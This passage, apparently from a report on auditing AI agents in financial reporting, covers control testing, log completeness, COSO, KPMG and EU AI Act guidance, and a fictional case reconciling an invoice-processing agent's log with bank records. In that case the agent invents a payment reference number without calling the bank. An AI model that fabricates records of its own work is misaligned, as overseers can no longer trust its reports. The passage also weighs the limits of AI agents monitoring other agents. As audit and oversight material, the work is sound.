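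The standard also ranks tests by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. From least to most, they are asking staff, watching the process, inspecting documents and performing the control again. For a log, performing the control again could mean sending 50 known tool calls through a test copy of the harness and counting the log entries. The 50 should include awkward cases, such as calls that the harness refuses, calls that time out and several calls in one reply. If the log has only 46 entries, the auditor has found a problem that interviews with the developers would probably not have revealed.

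Under AS 2201, the absence of errors in the accounts does not establish that a control works, so the auditor has to test the control directly, even if nobody has ever found an error in the log. If 40 logged payments all match the bank's records, that is good evidence about those 40 payments, but the harness might still drop a call whenever the bank's server is slow.

An auditor who relies on a control in a financial audit needs evidence that it worked throughout the period of reliance, which could be the whole year. A company that updates its harness every two weeks runs about 26 versions in a year. Few auditors would want to test every version, so most need another reason to believe that the updates did not affect the logging.

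### General controls for an agent

IT general controls can provide that reason, and each of the three kinds has a fairly close counterpart for an agent log.

| General control | Questions about the agent log | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Who can edit or delete entries? Can the agent? | List the accounts with write access, then use the agent's login to try to delete an entry from a test copy |
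| Program changes | Which versions of the harness, prompt and model ran on each date, and who approved them? | Compare the versions in use with the company's record of approved changes |
| Operations | What happens when the harness fails to write an entry? | Disconnect the log storage on a test copy and see whether an alarm goes off |

The accounting firm KPMG warns in *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) that shared service accounts weaken the audit trail. If three agents and an overnight script all sign in to the bank's website under one account, the bank's record cannot show which of them downloaded a file. KPMG suggests that companies ask whether each agent has its own user ID and permissions.

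Program changes are more complicated for an agent than for ordinary accounting software, because a new prompt or model can change the agent's behaviour as much as new code can. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) recommends controlling access and changes to all of these, as a company would for any other IT asset. (COSO is a private body sponsored by five accounting and finance associations, and its 2013 framework sets out what a system of internal control should contain.) The guidance also notes that models and settings can change "sometimes without visible notice", for example when a vendor releases an update. KPMG adds that an agent coordinating other agents may choose a model for each task, in which case the log needs to record the model's name and version at every step, not just at the start of the run.

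The third row is easy to overlook. If the log storage fills up at 2:10 a.m. and the agent carries on until 6:00, an alarm at least alerts the company to the gap. Without one, the remaining log may look complete. The company could instead make the agent stop whenever the harness can't write an entry. It would lose some work, but no action would go unlogged, and this seems the better choice for an agent that makes payments. A tamper-evident log would not help here, because it reveals only changes to entries that the harness wrote.

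People can also deliberately defeat general controls. AS 2201 acknowledges that managers can override controls and employees can collude to get around them. At Equity Funding, people outside the computer department had access to the machines and files, so evidence that the programs normally worked correctly would have been of little use.

### Carrying last year's test forward

AS 2201 permits auditors to benchmark an automated control instead of repeating their tests of it every year. The auditor first tests the control to establish a baseline. In later years, the auditor can conclude that the control still works if the general controls over program changes, access and operations are effective and the auditor continues to test them. The auditor must also verify that the control has not changed since the baseline.

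The reasoning is that a fully automated control generally isn't subject to human failure. A setting that blocked a second payment of the same invoice last year will block one this year if its code and the data it depends on are the same. A clerk who checked carefully for duplicates last year may be too tired or overworked to do so this year, or may have left the job.

Under AS 2201, a control is better suited to benchmarking if the auditor can match it to a defined program, the application rarely changes, and there is a reliable record of when the program was last compiled. Purchased software can be a particularly good candidate if the vendor doesn't let customers modify the source code. The auditor also has to consider the tables and settings that the control uses. The standard's example is a program that calculates interest, which may depend on a table of rates.

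Auditors eventually need a new baseline. When deciding whether to establish one, they consider the consequences of an error and whether the business has changed in a way that affects the control. For example, a control programmed on the assumption that a file contains only positive amounts would stop being effective once negative amounts appeared, even if nobody had changed the program.

### Logging code and an agent's summary

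The code that writes an agent log is ordinary software with fixed rules, so benchmarking should transfer to it fairly well. The auditor could run the 50-call test once and keep a hash of the logging code. If the hash is the same a year later, it shows that the code has not changed, and it is stronger evidence of this than a compilation date. The auditor would also have to check that this code was the version in use, and that settings such as the maximum length of a logged output had not changed.

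But the example of the negative amounts suggests a risk specific to agents. A new model can make an unchanged logger unreliable, because the logging code has to handle whatever the model sends. Most of the calls missing from SWE-agent's logs came from replies that contained several calls at once. A harness with this defect could pass a baseline test with a model that always makes one call at a time, then start losing entries when the company switches to a model that makes several at once. An auditor should therefore repeat the baseline test after a change of model, even if the logging code is identical.

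Benchmarking does not work for the agent's summary, because the model writes new text every month. If it leaves out a difference in one summary out of 20, an auditor who tests a single summary has a 95% chance of finding nothing wrong and learns very little about the other eleven months.

Even if the company could configure the model to give the same answer whenever it receives the same input, this would not solve the problem, because June's payments differ from May's. An auditor can read the rule a query uses to select differences and work out how it will treat next month's data, but a language model has no comparable rule to read.

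The company could instead measure how often the agent makes mistakes. COSO suggests testing performance on data with known answers. For example, the company might plant 200 differences in old bank data and find that the agent reports 194 of them, a miss rate of 3%. COSO expects companies to increasingly judge AI systems by tolerances, such as a maximum miss rate, set separately for accuracy, bias, data leakage and so on. AS 2201 allows this to some extent, since a control can be effective without working every time.

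A measured rate is useful, but it is a weaker basis for relying on a summary than a baseline is for relying on a query. The rate applies to the real months only if they resemble the test data, and the company would need to measure it again after each change to the prompt or model. It also matters which differences the agent misses, because six missed payments to an unknown supplier might do harm that six missed bank fees of $15 each would not.

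A simpler solution is to give the model less of the work. Ordinary code can compare the bank's list with the ledger and list the differences, and the agent can then investigate and explain them. The auditor can benchmark the code, so only the explanations need fresh testing each year.

### A manager's approval based on an agent's summary

In October 2013, the PCAOB's staff published Staff Audit Practice Alert 11, about common faults in audits of internal control. According to the alert, as summarized in the Center for Audit Quality's *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2013 Audit Cycle*, if a control uses a report from a computer system, the control's effectiveness depends partly on the controls over the report's accuracy and completeness. The auditor therefore has to test those controls too.

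Suppose that in the March bank reconciliation, the bank's list and the ledger differ in 61 places, but the agent's summary lists only 60, omitting a $48,000 payment to an unknown company. The controller investigates all 60, keeps good notes and signs off. An auditor who examined only the notes would find a diligent review and conclude that the control was effective, even though it could not have caught the missing payment.

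A summary can also be too vague to support a review. The alert's factors for judging the precision of a manager's review include how far the information is broken down and what triggers an investigation. If the agent writes that it "resolved several minor timing differences", the controller can't tell whether one of them was for $40,000.

This is still relevant to auditors thirteen years later. RSM's *PCAOB staff spotlight on auditor use of data and reports* (2024) lists the testing of controls over the data that a control's owner uses as a common area of deficiency in the 2021 and 2022 inspections. The contract dates that Deloitte did not test in Case 1 are a more recent example.

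COSO applies similar reasoning to "AI reliance", which exists when management uses an AI system's output as part of the evidence that a control over financial reporting works. In COSO's example, an AI system matches journal entries to supporting documents, and managers approve the entries using only its output. The company should then document the prompt, configuration and model version, justify its sampling, record how it resolved exceptions and keep enough evidence to show that the control worked.

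COSO's example of non-reliance is less convincing. The AI system suggests matches, and an employee repeats the matching for "all or a sample" of the items. The company is not relying on the system if the employee repeats all of the matching, but if the employee repeats only 25 matches out of 1,000, the company still depends on the system for the other 975. The sample provides evidence about those 975, but an auditor should probably treat the arrangement as reliance and expect the same documentation.

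### What COSO and KPMG ask of logs

Where AI affects areas of significant impact, COSO wants companies to keep enough information for an investigation or audit, such as logs of prompts, outputs, system messages, model versions, parameters and plugins. It calls for a full audit trail for transactions that an AI system posts without human involvement. More generally, it advises companies to treat AI outputs as claims that need evidence. It says the aim of documentation is traceability and warns against keeping too much.

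This is a good list of what a log should contain. Someone with all of this information could tell which model produced a summary and what information the model had received. However, COSO does not ask companies to test whether the log is complete. Its closest measure is a "provenance completeness rate" for data that an AI system extracts from documents, where provenance means details such as the source file and version. This rate would miss a record that never reached the system, because the record would have no provenance to measure.

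One of COSO's examples shows how a company can find such an omission. An AI process estimated expenses from past invoices. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly bills, the process failed to record the monthly expense. The accounting team caught the error at the end of the month by comparing recorded expenses with expected ones. A log of the process's entries would have contained no incorrect entries, because the error was a missing entry.

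KPMG's paper gives its advice as questions for management. The questions about logs cover to what extent, "if any", logs of agents' key actions are available, and how the company retains and reviews them. Others cover who can create or modify agents, how the company approves new models, and how it would notice a change in an agent's behaviour. These are sensible questions to ask before deploying an agent, but KPMG does not ask whether anyone has checked the log for missing actions, so a company could answer all of them well and still have a log like SWE-agent's.

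Neither publication is binding. According to KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026), COSO's frameworks set authoritative expectations, while guidance such as the AI publication helps companies apply them.

### When a vendor runs the agent

Many companies will use agents that vendors add to accounting software rather than build their own. A customer's auditor usually can't examine the vendor's systems, so the vendor may commission a SOC 1 report, in which another auditor examines the vendor's controls that affect customers' financial statements.

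Under AS 2201, a report that describes the vendor's controls but includes no tests of them provides no evidence that the controls worked. If the report does include tests, the auditor still has to consider which period, applications and controls they covered and what the results were.

KPMG doubts that standard SOC 1 reports cover all the risks of agents. A report may have only broad control objectives for the whole accounting system and none specifically for agents. For example, it might cover which employees can approve payments but not what the vendor's agent logs. The vendor may also rent its model from another company, whose controls are outside the report. KPMG advises customers to get reports from such subcontractors if they are significant.

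Some of the controls may be the customer's responsibility. A SOC 1 report can assume that someone at the customer reviews the agent's work before it enters the accounts. Under AS 2201, the customer's auditor has to evaluate whether the customer does this.

There is also a gap if a report covers January to September and the vendor switches on its agent in November, because the tests don't cover the agent. Under AS 2201, the auditor should ask management about any changes at the vendor if a significant period has passed since the tests. That works for a feature the vendor announces, but less well if the vendor replaces the model without telling its customers.

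Under AS 2201, the auditor can instead test the company's own checks on the vendor's work, such as reprocessing selected items or reconciling the vendor's reports with source documents. The auditor can also visit the vendor or ask for additional tests there. For the bank reconciliation, the easiest check would probably be for the company to compare the agent's results with the bank's statements. An AI certificate from the vendor would be less useful, since KPMG says such certificates generally don't address the specific risks to financial reporting.

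Bacudo (2026), in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*, reports that the AICPA has produced guidance on how a service provider's use of AI may affect SOC 1 and SOC 2 engagements (SOC 2 reports cover matters such as security and privacy). In October 2026 the AICPA also issued a practice aid that advises auditors to find out early how much a company relies on AI in its financial reporting. The AICPA plans to add more detail on evaluating audit evidence when a company uses AI. The PCAOB has not yet published its planned staff guidance on AI.

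### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires logging for "high-risk" AI systems. These include many systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that only reconciles a company's bank accounts would not normally be high-risk.

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring of the system after sale, or to the user's monitoring of its operation. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces to a database, the logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

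Articles 19 and 26 require providers (which develop a system or put it on the market under their own name) and deployers (which use it) to keep the automatic logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose. The minimum is six months unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires.

The six-month minimum is short for an annual audit. If an auditor began work in February 2029 on a company's 2028 accounts, the company might already have deleted the logs for the first seven months of the year without breaching the minimum. The auditor might then be unable to tell whether claims about the agent's work in those months are true. A company that expects its auditor to use the logs would need to keep them longer.

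These duties were originally due to apply in August 2026. The EU's 2026 amendments moved the date to December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover.

Article 12 does not require anyone to test whether a log is complete. Before putting a system on the market, the provider has to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. This assessment should establish that a logging function exists, but it is closer to a test of design than of operation. The article does not require the provider or deployer to compare the logs with a second record once the system is in use.

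Technical standards could fill in the details. The European draft prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Following a European standard creates a legal presumption of compliance with the requirements it covers, but only once the EU has cited the finished standard in its Official Journal. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, was also still a draft in 2025.

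The audit-record fields in the Internet Engineering Task Force draft from Case 6 would not reveal missing entries, since a harness that dropped every tenth tool call could still fill in every field for the other nine. To detect missing entries, a standard would have to require something like the 50-call test or a comparison with an independent record. For now, paragraph .10 sets the clearest duty to test completeness, and it applies only when a financial auditor uses the log as evidence.

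## Case 8: testing one month of an invoice-processing agent's log

Suppose a financial auditor has that duty at a building supplies distributor that pays its suppliers through an AI agent. The company, its payments and the test results are fictional. The agent reads each emailed invoice, compares it with the purchase order, gets a manager's approval in a separate system and pays through the bank's payment service. The company updates its ledger from the agent log, so the auditor needs to know whether the log for October 2026 is accurate and complete.

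The bank returns a reference number for every payment it accepts. The auditor's program finds 4,103 different reference numbers in the log, for payments totalling $9,776,000. The auditor then gets the bank's record directly, which the PCAOB's confirmation standard allows for cash. To do this, the auditor signs in to the bank's website with a read-only account and downloads the list of payments completed in October, which has 4,120 payments totalling $9,840,000.

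### Matching the log with the bank's list

The two counts differ by 17, but matching the reference numbers one by one turns up 29 exceptions.

| Where the payment appears | Payments | Amount |
|---|---:|---:|
| Log and bank's list | 4,097 | $9,760,950 |
| Bank's list only | 23 | $79,050 |
| Log only | 6 | $15,050 |

The difference of 17 is a net figure, like the gap in Case 1. Case 5 covered experiments with this type of two-way reconciliation. The program also compares the amount and the payee's account number for each of the 4,097 matches, and finds no differences.

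The PCAOB's evidence standard suggests testing every item when software can do the test effectively. If the auditor had instead picked 59 payments at random from the bank's list and looked for them in the log, the sample would have had a 72% chance of including none of the 23 missing payments.

### Investigating the 29 exceptions

The PCAOB's *AS 2301*, the standard on responding to risks, requires the auditor to determine whether items that need investigation, individually or together, indicate misstatements or control deficiencies. The table lists the auditor's findings.

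| Exceptions | Amount | Cause | Evidence |
|---|---:|---|---|
| **Bank's list only** | | | |
| 6 | $31,200 | An employee made the payments by hand | The employee's user ID on the bank's list, and the invoices |
| 3 | $8,900 | The agent paid on September 30 and the bank completed the payments on October 1 | The reference numbers in the September log |
| 8 | $22,400 | The bank's reply timed out | Log entries with the same payee and amount that end in an error |
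| 5 | $9,700 | The log storage failed for 11 minutes on October 14 | The storage system's error records and the times of the payments |
| 1 | $6,850 | Unknown | None yet |
| **Log only** | | | |
| 2 | $5,300 | The agent paid on October 31 and the bank completed the payments on November 2 | The bank's November list |
| 3 | $7,600 | The bank accepted the payments, then rejected them | The bank's list of rejected payments |
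| 1 | $2,150 | The agent wrote a reference number without calling the bank | No tool call in the log, and no such number at the bank |

Eleven of the exceptions are harmless. Five are timing differences, and the other six are the employee's payments, which don't belong in the agent log, although the auditor should check that they reached the ledger.

The eight timeouts did more damage. The bank had made the payments, but the harness received no reply and recorded an error. The agent retried five of the payments, so the company paid $14,100 twice. The second payments are among the 4,097 matches. Anyone reading only the log would see a failed attempt followed by a successful one and find nothing wrong. The agent reported the other three invoices as unpaid, so an employee might easily have paid them again.

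The auditor checks the five payments made during the storage failure against invoices and approvals and finds them correct. There is still a control deficiency, because the agent kept paying while the harness could not write to the log. The three rejected payments left suppliers unpaid while the ledger showed their invoices as settled. The invented reference number concerns only $2,150, but the auditor should search other months for reference numbers that appear in the agent's messages but not in the bank's replies.

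The remaining $6,850 went to a company not on the supplier list, through the agent's own bank login. If the model provider still has copies of October's model calls, the auditor can use them to narrow down the cause. If the copies include a request for this payment, either the harness failed to log it or someone deleted the entry. If they don't, a person or another program probably used the agent's login, and the auditor should treat the payment as a possible theft. The payment is less than 0.1% of the month's payments, but the PCAOB's *AS 2810 ARM Amendment* notes that an intentional misstatement can be material even if it is relatively small.

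The match covers only one bank account. If the agent can also use a company credit card, the auditor needs the card issuer's list too.

### Checking invoices and approvals

The bank's list confirms that the payments happened, but not that the company owed the money. To test whether it did, someone has to open the supplier's invoice, check the payee and amount, and find a valid approval in the approval system. Case 6 covers what counts as evidence of approval. If each check takes ten minutes, checking all 4,097 payments would take about 680 hours, so the auditor uses a sample.

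Under the PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, auditors should individually examine items for which they cannot justify accepting any sampling risk. Here the auditor checks all 12 matched payments above $50,000, which total $1,100,000. The auditor then picks 59 of the remaining 4,085 payments at random and finds no errors in them.

How many of the 4,085 could still be wrong? If a share *p* of them is wrong, a payment picked at random is correct with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* such payments are all correct with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

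(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Sample size, with no errors found | 95% upper limit on the error rate | Wrong payments among 4,085 at that rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 59 | 4.95% | 202 |
| 149 | 1.99% | 81 |
| 299 | 1.00% | 41 |

For samples of this size the limit is close to 3/*n*, so halving it requires testing about twice as many payments. The formula slightly overstates the limit because it ignores that the auditor never picks the same payment twice. It is consistent with an example in the PCAOB standard, in which an auditor who finds no deviations in 60 items may accept the risk that the true rate exceeds 5%.

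A limit of 4.95% means that if the true error rate were any higher, a sample of 59 would contain no errors less than one time in 20. It does not mean that 202 payments are likely to be wrong. A single error in the sample would raise the limit to about 7.8%.

### Where the formula does not apply

The formula assumes that every payment had the same chance of selection. If the auditor took the first 59 payments of the month, or let the company choose them, the limit would not be valid. Picking the 59 most suspicious payments might work better for finding errors, but under the PCAOB's evidence standard the auditor could not project the results to the other payments.

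The formula also works only if the auditor recognises the errors in the sample. An auditor who fails to detect a forged invoice will count it as correct, however large the sample.

An agent's errors may also be concentrated in one type of payment. Suppose the agent misreads every one of the 100 invoices in foreign currency. These are 2.4% of the payments, so a random sample of 59 has a 23% chance of including none of them. An auditor who suspects such a problem should sample those invoices separately. If the company switched the agent to a new model on October 20, the auditor should also sample the payments before and after that date separately, because the agent is effectively a different one after the switch.

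Finally, this limit does not cover payments missing from the log, which is true of any limit based on a sample of recorded items. The auditor sampled only payments that were in both records, so none of the 23 could have been picked.

### How materiality sets the sample size

Whether 59 payments are enough depends on how large an error the auditor can tolerate. The PCAOB defines tolerable misstatement as the most an account could be wrong without making the financial statements materially wrong when combined with other errors. Suppose the auditor sets it at $100,000 for October's payments.

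The 4,085 payments average about $2,120. If 202 of them were entirely wrong, the error would be roughly $428,000, far above the tolerable amount. With a clean sample of 299, the corresponding figures are 41 payments and $87,000. Both estimates assume that the wrong payments are of average size, but 41 payments of $40,000 would total $1.64 million.

To deal with this, auditors can sample dollars instead of payments. A $40,000 payment is then 20 times as likely to be picked as a $2,000 one. If the sample contains no errors, the upper limit on the dollars in error is about three times the total dollars paid, divided by the sample size. For the $8.66 million here, a limit of $100,000 requires about 260 selections.

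The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies, calls this allowance "basic precision" in its *Financial Audit Manual* (2026). The allowance exists even when a sample contains no errors. To judge overall exposure, GAO has auditors combine it with uncorrected errors and untested amounts. If the distributor did not correct the $14,100 of double payments, the auditor would have only $85,900 left for imprecision and would need just over 300 selections.

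A dollar threshold suits an audit of accounts, but a security team looking for misuse of the agent's bank login would want to know about every unexplained payment, including one for $6.85.

### Would a second AI agent help?

Another AI agent could read all 4,085 invoices overnight and remove the need for a sample. However, it might make the same mistakes as the agent that paid them.

Suppose a fraudster changes the bank details on some suppliers' invoices. The paying agent misses 10% of these changes, and so would the checking agent. If their misses were independent, only 1% of the changes would get past both. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander express the connection between the two agents' misses as a correlation, ρ. For two agents with the same miss rate *p*, the chance that both miss is

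p² + ρp(1 − p).

With ρ = 0.5, this is 5.5%. The second agent then catches 45% of what the first missed, instead of 90%, and with ρ = 1 it catches none of it.

Adding more agents has a limited effect. If *n* reviewers all have the same correlation with one another, their average is as variable as that of a smaller number of independent reviewers:

effective opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

At ρ = 0.5, two reviewers are equivalent to 1.33 independent reviewers, five to 1.67 and ten to 1.82. Adding reviewers moves this number toward 1/ρ, which is 2 here, but never above it.

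Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation between the errors of nine models from seven families. The models judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The average correlation was 0.391, which makes the nine models' votes equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

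These models are now old, and their task was judging sentences rather than auditing. But they came from different developers, and two copies of one model would probably share even more errors.

The two-opinion limit describes how much the average of many reviews can improve, but not how often every reviewer misses the same fault. Ghanem and Al-Bander report this criticism from Taiko Toeda, who replicated their calculations. With a 10% miss rate and a correlation of about 0.44, nine reviewers might all miss 4.64% of faults if some faults fool every reviewer, or 0.94% if faults only differ in difficulty. Data on pairs of reviewers cannot distinguish these two cases. Large panels may therefore be more useful than the two-opinion limit suggests, but an auditor would need test results from at least three reviewers to find out.

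### The 5.9% detection figure

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how many missed faults an internal audit team would catch if it checked a procurement agent with a second agent from the same model family. For faults that leave a trace in ordinary logs, such as a duplicate invoice with altered bank details, the team would find and report 5.9% of what the first agent missed.

The 5.9% figure comes from a model with assumed parameters, not from a measurement. The model assumes that each agent misses 10% of faults, that 90% of those misses have a shared cause, and that the team reports 60% of the faults its agent finds. The second agent then catches 9.9% of the missed faults, and the team reports 60% of those, which is 5.9% of the missed faults. With other plausible values for the share of misses with a common cause and for the reporting rate, the result ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. The model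 also leaves out faults the human auditors might find themselves, so 5.9% is not an estimate of the success rate of internal audits.

The proposed remedy doesn't depend on the exact figure. Ordinary code can compare the bank details on every invoice with those in the supplier file, and it won't miss a difference for the reasons a language model might. The distributor's auditor could run such code on all 4,085 payments, have a model from another developer flag unusual invoices, and still have a person check the random sample. The auditor could then also use the sample to estimate what the code and the model had missed.

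### Actions that leave no outside trace

The bank has a record of payments, but much of the agent's other work leaves no record outside the company. For example, the agent may have read a supplier's contract before paying, or considered holding an invoice and decided against it.

File reads can leave traces inside the company. The file server may record that the agent's account opened the contract, and a copy of the model traffic would show whether the text reached the model. Neither establishes that the model took the text into account. To test that, the auditor could give a test copy of the agent 40 invoices whose prices conflict with the contracts and count how many it flags. Ghanem and Al-Bander include a similar step in their audit procedure and recommend running it with a model that differs from the agent's. If the agent flagged all 40, the formula above would give an upper limit of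 7.2% on its miss rate for invoices like these. This would be evidence of how the agent tends to behave, but it wouldn't establish what the agent read on October 9.

Rejected options are harder to test. The log may contain the model's written reasoning, but that is the agent's own account. An auditor can more easily test the results of the decisions. Each invoice should have ended in a payment, a refusal or a place in the queue, so checking the mail gateway's list of emails that delivered invoices against these results would reveal an invoice that the agent had silently dropped. A person could also review a sample of refused invoices and decide each one again from the same documents.

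These tests can show whether a refusal was right, but not which alternatives the agent weighed, so they could not confirm or refute a claim that it "considered all available discounts."

### Grading the records and declaring what they cover

The October test uses records of very different quality. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence from 0 to 3 by who could have altered it undetected.

| Grade | Who could falsify the record undetected | Example for October |
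|---:|---|---|
| 0 | Anyone, including the agent | The agent's final report |
| 1 | The company or the provider running the agent, but not the agent | The agent log, if the agent cannot write to it |
| 2 | Nobody after the entry is signed, but the provider could have signed a false one | A signed log whose hashes an outsider holds |
| 3 | Only someone who defeats the protective hardware | A log from hardware that can prove which program produced it |

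A conclusion gets the lowest grade of any record it depends on. The distributor's log is grade 1 because the IT department could rewrite it.

The bank's list fits the scale badly. It deserves a high grade because neither the agent nor the company could have altered it, but the paper's step-by-step procedure gives 0 to any record that is neither signed nor a provider's log. The list would therefore get the same grade as the agent's own report. The scale is more useful for comparing versions of an agent log than for ranking outside evidence.

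A record with a high grade can also be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that recorded hashes of public web pages. Its program stopped reading at 8,388,608 bytes, and 74 addresses returned exactly that amount. The hash of a truncated page can be correct, signed and protected by special hardware, but it is evidence only about the part the program read.

They therefore want each important record to come with a separate declaration of its scope, stating whether the reading finished, which population the record came from, and what was left out and why. For the bank's list, the declaration might read, "Download finished; all payments completed from this account from October 1 to 31; rejected payments excluded." If the bank's website had exported only the first 4,000 rows, the list would have been genuine but incomplete, and about 120 real payments in the log would have looked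 invented.

### Cost and privacy

The PCAOB justifies sampling by weighing the cost of examining everything against the harm of a wrong conclusion. If writing the distributor's matching program takes a day and investigating each exception takes an hour, the full test takes less than 40 hours, and it found the double payments and the possible theft. Testing the sample of 299 takes about 50 hours and would find neither problem if the sample were clean.

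The company should therefore run the match every month, but it doesn't need a new sample of 299 each time. Population size has almost no effect on the sample size needed for a given error rate. A clean random sample of 299 from the whole year would give the same 1% limit for about 49,000 payments as it does for October's 4,085. But 1% of the year's payments is about 490, and that many faulty payments could all fall in one month.

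Fuller logs would make some of this work easier, but they would also record more private information. An invoice from a self-employed plumber may include a home address and personal bank details, and an agent that searches a mailbox for a purchase order may copy employees' private messages into its log. *When Agents Act Unwatched* warns that a full trace can expose sensitive data, while a summary can leave out the evidence someone needs to challenge a decision. It also cites research in which record-keeping for accountability raised concerns about surveillance.

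Its solution is to give each reader a different view of the same record. The auditor might see every payment, while a supplier who complains would see only the entries about its own invoices. This restricts who can read the data without reducing how much the company stores.

Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that higher evidence grades require keeping more records for longer, and advise protecting only the records that a conclusion depends on. For the October match, the auditor needed little more than the time, reference number, payee, amount, invoice number and approval of each payment, plus any errors. The company could keep these in a tamper-evident log, with a hash of each invoice, and store the invoices and the rest of the agent's messages separately. It could then delete the messages after a fixed period without breaking the hash chain, but an auditor might later be unable to find out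 why the agent had paid a particular invoice.
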